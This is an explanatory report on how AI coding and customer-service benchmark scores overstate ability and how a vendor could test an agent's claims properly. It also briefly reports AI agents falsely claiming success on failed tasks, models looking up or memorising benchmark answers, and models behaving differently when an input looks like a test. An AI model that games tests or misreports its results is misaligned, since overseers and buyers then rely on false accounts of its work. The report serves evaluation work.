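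In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. One test, for example, loads a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. For one of these tasks, the original fix dealt with three separate bugs and the tests covered all three, but the description included only the last. Another 5.1% had assorted other problems.

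The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect more faults. Those faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, so 16% is best read as a minimum. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10% after reviewing 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and they had tried to be strict. Careful reviewers evidently differ considerably on what counts as a broken task.

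If no model can pass those 82 tasks except by luck or prior knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models were already within three points of that. A model that scored 90% would have passed at least 32 of the 82 tasks by luck or prior knowledge.

### Questions the model has already seen

A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the answer. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django, having apparently learned of it from the project's public release notes.

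This is contamination, and it is hard to avoid. Language models learn from enormous collections of web text, and the code, bug reports and fixes behind SWE-bench are all on the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways in which test questions get into training data:

- Developers collect the benchmark's own files along with everything else.
- They collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions.
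- They train the model on sets of exercises that resemble the benchmark.
- They add the questions on purpose to get a higher score.

Only the last of these is cheating. A developer who deletes exact copies of the test questions from the training data will still miss paraphrases and translations.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models were a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each reproduced details of some tasks that it could only have known from training. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced the description and the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so the evidence shows that contamination happened but not how many points it added to any model's score.

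*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier controlled experiments in which researchers deliberately put test questions into training data. The models memorized the questions and scored higher as a result. The effect grew with model size and with how often the questions appeared in the data.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined how large the effect can be in four public base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, on raw text. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the answers. One reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", from the original. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a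 well-known set of short programming problems, along with the reference solutions.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first of the four models to last. Two of the others lost less than 1.5 points. The true effect of memorization could be smaller, because a model might have been able to solve some of the questions it had memorized, or larger, because the adjustment misses questions that a model had memorized but did not reproduce.

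A company can also tune a model towards a known test without training on its questions, such as by practicing on similar tasks or on the same answer format. To look for this, the researchers repeated an earlier experiment that made small changes to 89 coding tasks. A typical change was to require lowercase filenames. The success rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and that of Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the changed tasks may be harder, but drops of 13 and 16 points seem large for such small changes.

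The refund vendor could have the same problem on a small scale. If its engineers looked at the agent's failures on the 500 requests, rewrote the agent's instructions and ran the test again until it reached 96%, then those instructions partly reflect the 500 requests. This can happen without anyone intending it, because engineers normally work this way when they have only one test set.

### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

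When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but it was rarer and milder. According to Scale Labs, the best models scored around 23% on SWE-Bench Pro at launch, while scoring over 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that the company audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each suspicious task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI put the share of broken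 tasks at "roughly 30%" and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark less than half a year after making it.

Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions left out requirements or misled the model. These faults lower scores, but other tests barely checked the requested feature, which raises them.

Both kinds of fault mattered. If all 200 broken tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 72.6%. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 passes, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200. If 249 tasks were broken, as the engineers counted, it passed at least 105 of them. Weak tests would explain some of these passes. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered it or looked it up during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report for the coding company Cursor, Jain found that one model's score on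 SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% once it could no longer access the web or the project's later history.

The models do seem to have improved. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired version of the benchmark from Scale AI and Reflection AI. The companies repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. When they rewrote a faulty description that reviewers had flagged, they gave the new text to a second engineer who had never seen the task, and kept the change only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. They also cut off the models' access to the web. The best system then solved 99.4% of the tasks.

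| Fault in the original task | Usual effect on the score | Tasks repaired or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description never states | Lowers it | 141 |
| Description contradicts the tests | Lowers it | 15 |
| Grading software or test environment is faulty | Lowers it | 247 |
| Description gives away the solution | Raises it | 22 |
| Tests miss part of the job | Raises it | 34 |
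| Other | Unclear | 21 |

The total of 480 is not comparable with OpenAI's 249 because in 223 cases the repairers changed only the grading files, often just to stop the grader from running hundreds of unrelated tests. Many of those tasks probably graded most solutions correctly before the repairs. But the table suggests that faulty tasks were lowering scores while weak tests and looked-up answers were raising them. The published 80.3% was the net result, and nobody could have worked out the separate effects from that number alone. The repairs also don't address memorization, since all of these fixes were public before the developers trained the models, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge.

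### Tests that accept faulty code

Audits that start from a model's failures will mostly find tests that are too strict, so auditors have to review the model's passes to find tests that are too lenient.

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, one programmer checked 100 random tasks from it with the help of Anthropic's Claude. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that the most common fault in the tests was leniency. One task asked for a way to register on a website without an email address, but its tests supplied an email address every time. Another test required a wrong answer. It checked whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4, and marked the code correct only if it returned "false".

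Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, automated the search and ran it on 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. For each solution, an AI agent listed what the task description required and wrote new tests for requirements that the solution seemed to violate. A new test counted only if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it, and a second agent rejected tests that required more than the description did. Even with both checks, 34.4% of the solutions failed.

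The failure rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, where the audit lowered one model's score from 80.5% to 74.4%. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, the failure rate was 29.2%, and the same model's score fell from 51.4% to 36.4%. The audit only examines passes, so it can lower a score but never raise one. It also treats a missed rare case the same as a fix that doesn't work. The lower scores are therefore stricter, but whether they are fairer depends on what someone wants to claim.

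Newer benchmarks also have this problem. Datacurve, a data company, wrote the 113 tasks in DeepSWE from scratch, which Epoch AI notes should limit contamination. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes Datacurve's comparison of DeepSWE with SWE-Bench Pro, in which an AI judge assessed solutions to 30 random tasks from each. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. Yet Yao and colleagues found that 43.5% of the passing solutions on DeepSWE broke a stated requirement. *Veritas* (2026), another audit, found that 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks gave full marks to the reference solution even after part of it was removed. The three audits used different standards, but the most favorable result came from the benchmark's maker, which may not be a coincidence.

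Datacurve's figures for SWE-Bench Pro allow a rough calculation of what such errors do to a score. Let s be the share of solutions that are really correct, r the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and a the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The score is then

s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a.

With r = 0.24 and a = 0.085, a model that is right 10% of the time scores about 15%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores about 69%. The grader's errors raise the weak model's score and lower the strong one's, so the difference between them shrinks from 80 points to 54. Under this formula, no model could score above 76%. The best models did, so the error rates must vary from model to model, and a single correction factor won't make the scores reliable.

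Customer-service tests have weak graders too. τ²-bench checks whether the company's database is correct after a conversation and whether the agent took certain expected actions. According to *Veritas*, 57 of its 146 tasks have weak grading. In 33 of these, the grader accepted a slightly wrong result. In the other 24, an agent that did nothing passed the database check, presumably because the database wasn't supposed to change.

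This could easily happen to the refund vendor. If 150 of its 500 requests deserve a refusal and its graders check only whether the right amount of money moved, an agent that crashed and answered nobody would score 30%.

### What the people in charge of the code would accept

Even a well-made test covers only what a program can check. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how much such tests miss. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. METR had four maintainers, from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified, review 296 PRs written by five AI models released between 2024 and 2025. The PRs covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of the 296 PRs, 265 had passed the automated tests, and METR included 31 that had failed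 as a check on the tests.

Maintainers differ in their tastes and can be inconsistent, so a rejection doesn't prove that a change was poor. To measure this noise, METR also asked them to review 47 of the original human-written fixes, without saying who had written which change. The projects had accepted all of these fixes years before, but the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passed the automated tests on 70% of tasks and the maintainers would accept its work on 34%, the corrected acceptance rate is 34/68, or 50%, and the gap shrinks from 36 points to 20. Across the five models, the corrected acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below the automated score (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 34.9 points without the correction. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the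 changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise.

The correction assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI-written changes as often as good human ones. But the maintainers may have recognized some of the human fixes, since these were already part of their projects. If that made them more lenient, the true baseline is below 68% and the gap is smaller than 24 points.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the automated tests. Among the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 tasks, it found only one task where the tests had rejected an acceptable change. OpenAI's audit had found unfair tests in most of the hard tasks it examined, but the two findings are compatible, because an unfair test changes the result only when a model's solution is otherwise acceptable, and 27 tasks is a small sample.

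The maintainers rejected some changes for not fixing the bug and others for fixing it but breaking something else. Many of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A buyer would call the first two kinds failures under almost any reading of "resolves". The third kind matters if the buyer expects to use the code as it comes, but much less if an engineer will tidy it up.

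METR cautions that the study doesn't show the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments from a maintainer, and better instructions might well have fixed many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also had to work without the automated checks they normally rely on, and newer models may do better. METR found what it calls weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the difference was no longer significant when METR left out models that had not been the best of their time.

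The 24-point gap was measured on five models, three projects and one benchmark, so it should not serve as a standard discount on other scores. The method can be reused, however. The refund vendor could ask a few experienced employees of a retailer to review the agent's "correct" decisions, mixed with decisions by human staff, without telling them which are which.

### How common these weaknesses are

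Coding benchmarks get more scrutiny than most, so other benchmarks may have faults that nobody has looked for. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed these down with search terms and an AI model, and had 29 experts read what remained. *The Benchmark Trap* cites this review's figure on contested definitions.

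| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure (47.8% of these definitions are contested) | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Reused tasks from existing benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
| Drew tasks at random, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Graded by exact match with a reference answer, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
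| Gave evidence that they measured what they were meant to | 53.4% |

For someone who wants to advertise a score, the rows on real-world tasks and random selection matter most, because a percentage from constructed or hand-picked tasks is weak evidence of how often a product will succeed with customers. The reviewers use AIME, a mathematics competition, to show how a convenient source of questions can mislead. AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model can do well on them and still go wrong when the numbers are awkward. The 16.0% figure means that most of these papers gave readers no way to tell a real difference between two models from chance, which the section on reliability discusses.

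The review covers papers only up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect, so small differences between these percentages don't mean much, but the general picture doesn't depend on them.

### Rankings are more trustworthy than percentages

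Despite these faults, people use benchmarks mainly because they test different models on the same tasks. A benchmark that is unfair to every model in the same way can still show which model is better. A company's private test of its own product can't show this, because the company hasn't run it on competitors' models.

Benchmarks also tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, a measure that is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. If scores were mostly noise, or mostly the result of each company cheating on its favorite test, the correlations would be much lower.

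Some of this agreement is less impressive than it looks. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, and the models often spanned many years. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on practically any test, which raises the correlation but doesn't help a buyer choose between two models from this autumn. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* adds that the common factor researchers extract from many benchmarks often tracks model size. The thesis does find that many benchmarks together can estimate an ability better than any single one, provided that the analysis treats size separately.

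Two benchmarks can rank models in the same order and still give very different percentages. The best models of 2025 scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified but about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro, although both use programming tasks from real projects. Neither score is a general success rate for those models at programming.

The test setup can matter just as much. Brand and Denain ran one DeepSeek model with Epoch AI's software and got 33% on SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with different software. The choice of software matters less for some recent models. When Dan and colleagues ran three models with three sets of tools each, two models' scores varied by less than two points and the third's by 7.5. But setups still differ in other ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.4% on SWE-Bench Pro in the *TestJack* study and 95.5% on the repaired version, where it also had different tools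 and a higher reasoning setting. An ad could cite either figure as "its SWE-Bench Pro score".

Some outside evaluators keep the test setup constant to make comparisons fair. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs every model with the same basic tools, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes runs without access to the network or later code history.

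### Claims that a score does support

A benchmark score supports a factual statement about the test, such as "GLM-5.3 solved 95.6% of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, using mini-swe-agent, with 50 minutes per task." Dan and colleagues have the results to back up this statement. It includes the model, the benchmark version and the main parts of the setup, so anyone who doubts it can repeat the test.

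A benchmark score can also support a comparison if the models took the same version of the test under similar conditions and the difference is large enough. In the same study, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9%, about five tasks fewer than GLM-5.3, which is too small a difference to call either model better. Haiku 5.5 solved 87.2%, so it is safe to conclude that GLM-5.3 did better on these tasks, although the two did not have identical settings.

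Inside a company, benchmark scores are useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. A benchmark that good systems solve almost completely can also help catch faulty updates. If an updated coding agent suddenly fails tasks that every recent system can do, something has probably gone wrong with the update.

Scores can be stronger evidence against a claim than for one. If a vendor says its agent "handles any coding task," failures on fairly graded tasks contradict the claim. The FTC used NIST's face recognition results against IntelliVision in much this way. But success on a few hundred known tasks can't establish that the agent will succeed on every task a customer might bring. A low score still needs checking before anyone relies on it, because the grader may have rejected good answers.

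A benchmark score alone can't support a claim about an agent's success rate in customers' work. Scale AI tells engineering managers in its *SWE-Bench Pro* announcement that the only true measure of a coding agent is how it performs on their own code. The refund vendor has even less support for such a claim, because τ²-bench would have tested only the underlying model and not the agent on sale. The vendor may truthfully write "built on a model that scored 90% on τ²-bench", if the model did. But a shop owner who has never heard of τ²-bench may well read this as a promise that the agent gets nine out of ten refunds right, and under the FTC's rules on implied claims the vendor would then need evidence for that too.

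## Testing the product in the conditions where it will be used

To support a claim about its own agent, the refund vendor has to test that agent on requests like those its buyers' customers will send. No advertising rule explains how to run such a test, but NIST released voluntary draft guidance on benchmark evaluation, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers three stages: choosing what to measure, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

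Smith (2026) writes in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST wants evaluators to start by writing down what they intend to measure and how they will use the result. NIST also wants them to say whether a test measures this directly or through a proxy, make the test conditions resemble real use, report the uncertainty in the score, and limit their claims to what they tested. Smith adds that automated benchmarks work best on tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. That description fits simple refund requests fairly well, but not a dispute over who damaged a coat.

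Two later documents go further. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network, whose ten members include the United States, wrote it for outside testers, but most of it works just as well inside a company. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft from NIST, describes a four-stage method for designing a test around an organization's goals. Neither document binds advertisers, but the FTC considers what evidence experts in a field regard as reasonable, and documents like these may come to influence those experts' views.

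For a vendor with a product to advertise, the work comes down to nine steps:

1. Write the claim as a statement that a test could contradict.
2. Define the target population.
3. List the contexts that matter.
4. Draw a random or stratified sample from real or realistic use.
5. Freeze the version of the product that customers will get.
6. Fix the outcome measure and the pass mark.
7. Grade blind, and check that the graders agree.
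8. Keep the test items away from the developers.
9. Record failures and contrary results.

### The claim and the requests it covers

The claim "Resolves 96% of refund requests correctly" is too loose to test. The vendor could instead write: "Of all refund requests that shoppers send to US online clothing stores, the agent settles at least 90% without help from an employee, makes the decision that the store's policy requires, and pays the right amount to the right person." This wording would not suit an advertisement, but two people who read it would count the same requests as successes. The International Network notes that writing a precise definition in advance also limits what the evaluator can claim afterwards.

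The target population here is every refund request that reaches the agent at such a store. It includes requests that the agent passes to an employee, which count as unresolved, and requests that are rude, misspelled or missing an order number. If the vendor also wants to sell to electronics stores, it has to test there too or limit the claim to clothing stores.

Within this population, the vendor should list the contexts where accuracy probably differs or where errors would be especially harmful. Suppose it chooses three: simple requests in English, disputed requests in English, and all requests in other languages. The contexts must not overlap, or some requests would count twice.

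### How the mix of requests changes the score

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If w is a context's share of all requests and a is the agent's accuracy in that context, then

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃.

Suppose a proper test gives these results:

| Context | Share of real requests | Accuracy | Share × accuracy | Errors per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 60% | 97% | 58.2% | 180 |
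| Disputed | 25% | 88% | 22.0% | 300 |
| Non-English | 15% | 80% | 12.0% | 300 |
| All requests | 100% | | 92.2% | 780 |

The vendor's curated set of 500 had a different mix, with 90% simple requests, 10% disputed ones and none in other languages. The agent's expected score on that set is 0.90 × 97% + 0.10 × 88% = 96.1%, or about 480 out of 500. So the vendor's original result was accurate for the requests it chose, and the mix of requests accounts for the whole drop to 92.2% in real use. That drop doubles the error rate, from 3.9% to 7.8%.

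The 92.2% is correct only for stores with the same mix of requests. A store that gets 40% simple, 20% disputed and 40% non-English requests should expect 88.4%. Its owner can calculate this if the vendor publishes the accuracy for each type of request, but not from the average alone.

An average can also rise while one group of customers gets worse service. Suppose an update raises an agent's accuracy on simple requests to 99.5% but lowers it on non-English requests from 80% to 72%. Overall accuracy rises from 92.2% to 92.5%, so a vendor that looked only at the total would release the update. Workado's detector did badly on a type of text its customers cared about, and scoring each type separately would have shown this before the company advertised.

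People are not very good at predicting which cases will be hard for an AI system. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* compared question writers' difficulty labels for a set of science questions with how well 22 language models answered them, and found only a weak relationship. The vendor should therefore also check for poor performance in groups it did not list, such as requests about gift cards. If it checks dozens of groups, a few will look bad by chance, so it should test any surprising result again on new requests.

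### Drawing the sample

The simplest method is to number every request that arrived during a set period and have a computer pick 2,000 at random. The sample will have roughly the real mix, with about 1,200 simple, 500 disputed and 300 non-English requests. The period should be long enough to include the busy and unusual parts of the year, since returns of Christmas presents may differ from returns in June.

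With a stratified sample, the vendor decides how many requests to draw from each context and picks them at random within it. Drawing 700 from each would give a much more precise figure for non-English requests. To get the overall rate, the vendor must then weight each context's result by its real share of requests. Simply pooling the results would give about 88.3%, because the harder contexts would be overrepresented.

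Staff may remove spam and duplicates, provided that they write the rule first and report how many requests it removed. They should leave the rest as customers wrote them, because results on tidy test items can be misleading. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on US medical licensing exams, and matched each to ten real hospital cases that involved the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 was right on 71% of the exam questions but only 28% of the real cases. Llama 3 scored lower than GPT-4 on the exam questions, at 54%, but higher on the real cases, at 48%.

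When GPT-4 had answered an exam question correctly, it got 29% of the matching hospital cases right, compared with 28% overall. A correct exam answer was therefore almost useless for predicting whether it would get the matching real case right. These models are old, and some of the drop has other causes. The exam was multiple choice and the hospital cases were not, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and two cases with the same diagnosis can differ greatly in difficulty. But the real notes were also full of irrelevant detail that the exam writers had left out, and refund requests also contain a lot of it.

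A new vendor has no live requests to sample, but it can ask a few stores for past requests that their employees handled. Because these conversations are finished, the file contains no answer if the agent asks a question that the employee didn't ask. The vendor can therefore use past requests to test the agent's decisions, but it needs a live pilot to test whether the agent can see a request through to the end, perhaps with an employee approving each payment at first.

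Requests written by staff or by another AI model are the weakest substitute for real ones, because they tend to be clearer and more cooperative. One lesson from AI Verify Foundation's (2025) testing pilot in Singapore is headed "Don't expect test data to be fit for purpose". The International Network also warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and a customer called "Test User 14" would suggest one.

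The stores that agree to share their records may be the vendor's happiest customers, and drawing more requests from the same stores won't fix this. The vendor should recruit stores of different sizes and types, and say how many took part.

### Testing the version that customers will get

The vendor should test the complete agent, with the same model, instructions, tools and settings that buyers will receive. A vendor can easily make the mistake of letting the model reason for longer during the test than it can afford in daily use, and would then be measuring a more expensive product than the one it sells.

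Freezing the version is difficult when another company supplies the model. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) note that a commercial model can change while its version name stays the same. They also cite a study in which changing only the format of the instructions shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The vendor should record the exact instructions and test dates, and keep a small set of requests to rerun later. If the agent's answers to these change noticeably when the vendor has changed nothing, the supplier has probably altered something, and the old result may no longer apply.

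### What to count as success

Productivity claims depend heavily on which outcome a company chooses to measure. *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) is a decision by the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body that the US advertising industry set up to review national advertising. Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Excel. Microsoft's website stated that 67% of users "say they are more productive" after six weeks with Copilot, rising to 70% by week ten and 75% after that.

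Microsoft surveyed 885 business users, who rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with statements about Copilot's benefits. The National Advertising Division found that the survey measured perceived productivity and was not a good fit for an objective claim. People know that Copilot is supposed to make them productive, which may influence their answers. Including the word "say" in the claim did not solve the problem, because the claim still gave specific percentages and time periods. The Division recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Microsoft disagreed with some of the conclusions but agreed to follow the recommendations.

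Even if Microsoft's sentence was literally true, a manager deciding whether to pay for Copilot wants to know whether employees will get more done, and would read the percentages as evidence that they will. But people can report improvements that measurements do not find, as the students in the mouse experiment did. The three figures also seem to come from different people, grouped by how long they had used Copilot, so the percentages may have risen because those who found it useless gave up before week ten.

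The decision does not specify what evidence would have been enough. Microsoft had also claimed that users completed everyday tasks 29% faster and wrote first drafts 43% faster, but it permanently withdrew these claims during the inquiry, so the Division did not assess them.

Microsoft did better where it had data on ordinary use. The Division read Microsoft's claims about summarizing files as implying no important limits on file size, although Copilot could summarize only about 80,000 words at a time. But Microsoft's records of customers' activity in a typical work week showed that very few files exceeded the limits, and the Division accepted that the limits did not affect how people used the product. A laboratory test of very long files would have made the limits look important, but it would have been less relevant to buyers.

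Testers who measure behavior instead of opinions still have to choose which behavior to measure. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub who had adopted AI coding tools. They matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the current year were probably using it privately. The table shows the estimated combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

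| What the researchers counted | Output after adoption, compared with 1 before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A seller of coding tools could use these results to advertise 17 times the output, a 180% increase in commits or a 30% increase in releases, all for the same developers. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each later stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They also found that the number of new apps had grown across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

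The developers in the study chose to adopt the tools, so the matching may not remove every difference between them and the comparison group. The researchers could judge software quality only indirectly, and the data left out most software that companies write for their own use. But these limits are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 17.3 versus 1.3. The first row could support a claim that a tool helps developers "write more code", but a claim that it helps them "ship more software" needs support from the last row.

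For the refund agent, the equivalent of lines of code is the number of requests it closes. An agent could close nearly every request within a minute and still leave customers unpaid. The vendor's testable statement requires a correct decision and a correct payment, which is closer to what a store owner wants. If the vendor instead counts customers who write in again, someone should review those cases and include only the ones where the agent was wrong, since a customer it rightly refused may come back several times.

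The vendor should also set the pass mark before anyone sees a result. For example, it might decide to advertise "at least 90%" only if the test supports that figure after allowing for chance, and only if accuracy is at least 75% in every context. If it waited, it could call any score a success, or respond to a bad result by saying that the claim never covered disputed requests.

### Grading the answers

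Somebody has to check whether each refund decision was correct, ideally two people who know the store's policy and independently work out the right decision before seeing the agent's. The vendor can mix in decisions by human employees and hide which are which, as METR did in its study of code changes. This reduces any bias for or against the agent and lets the vendor compare the agent's accuracy with the employees'.

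Simple agreement between graders can be misleading when most decisions are correct. Suppose that two graders each mark 92% of decisions as correct without reading them. They would still agree about 85% of the time, since 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the graders agreed on 90% of the decisions, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Such poor agreement would probably mean the policy is unclear or the graders need better instructions. A third person should settle the disagreements without knowing who made the original decision. Where the policy allows two answers, the vendor should set a rule in advance, such as accepting either, and report how often it used the rule.

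Graders should check what happened rather than rely on the agent's account. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents doing professional tasks, found that every model tested sometimes reported success on a task it had failed. A refund agent, for example, may tell a customer that the money is on its way when the payment never went through, so graders need to see the payment record.

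### When the grader is an AI model

Many companies use an AI model as the grader because it is cheap and fast. The grader's errors distort the score in the same way as faulty benchmark tests do, so the same formula applies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) writes it in terms of sensitivity, the share of correct answers that the grader marks as correct (1 − r in the earlier formula), and specificity, the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong (1 − a). In the paper's example, the grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. That grader overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is higher.

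Suppose the refund vendor's AI grader has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 70%. It would report an overall success rate of 92.7% for the agent, close to the true 92.2%, and the vendor might conclude that the grader works well. But it would report 84.4% on non-English requests, where the true rate is 80%, and 96.0% on simple requests, where the true rate is 97%. The grader's two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the total, but they make the agent look better than it is on non-English requests, its weakest context.

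To find the grader's sensitivity and specificity, people have to grade a sample of the same answers. The vendor can then correct the score:

corrected accuracy = (reported score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the non-English requests, this gives (0.844 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.544 / 0.68, or 80%. Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the human-graded sample, which a company would easily forget.

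The vendor can't reuse these numbers from another product. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested AI graders on exam answers from two small language models. He scored each grader by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth and 1 for a perfect one. On mathematics, one grader scored 0.40 for the first model's answers and 0.52 for the second's. On biology, the same grader scored 0.09 and 0.38. When Fiedler applied a single correction to both models, one comparison gave a high-confidence result in the wrong direction.

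The vendor should check its grader on this agent's answers separately in each context, with particular care for non-English requests. If the grader and the agent use the same underlying model, they may misread a Portuguese complaint in the same way, and the grader will then approve the mistake.

Checking the grader properly takes a lot of human work when the agent is mostly right, because people need a reasonable number of wrong decisions to estimate specificity. At an error rate of 7.8%, they would have to review about 1,280 random decisions to find 100 wrong ones, which is nearly two-thirds of the vendor's sample of 2,000. For a single test of this size, the vendor may as well have people grade everything. An AI grader is more useful for frequent or very large tests, though a new version of the agent may make different mistakes, and the grader may then need to be checked again.

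### Keeping the test separate and the records complete

Developers should not see the test requests before the final run. The International Network says that tuning a system on the data used for its final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It suggests dividing the items into three sets: a handful for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. These shares are a rule of thumb, and a vendor with 100,000 past requests could tune on a small part of those requests.

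Someone outside the engineering team should draw the test requests and store them where the engineers can't access them. All requests from one customer should go into the same set. Otherwise, the engineers could tune the agent on a complaint and then test it on the customer's follow-up.

The vendor can keep the test requests from engineers until it has recorded the final score, then let them read the failures closely so they can fix them. After that, the requests become tuning material, and the next version needs a new sample. A company with live customers can draw that sample from the new requests it gets every day, which a fixed public benchmark can't provide.

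The records should cover all runs, labelled as debugging, tuning or final, with the agent's full transcripts and the graders' verdicts. A vendor that keeps only its best result can mislead itself as well as its customers. If an agent's true accuracy were 92.2% and the vendor ran ten separate tests of 500 random requests each, the best result would be about 94% on average. To guard against this, the vendor can write down its plan and have someone approve it before the test starts, which researchers call preregistration. If the agent fails the first test and the vendor improves it and tests it again, the vendor should keep both results.

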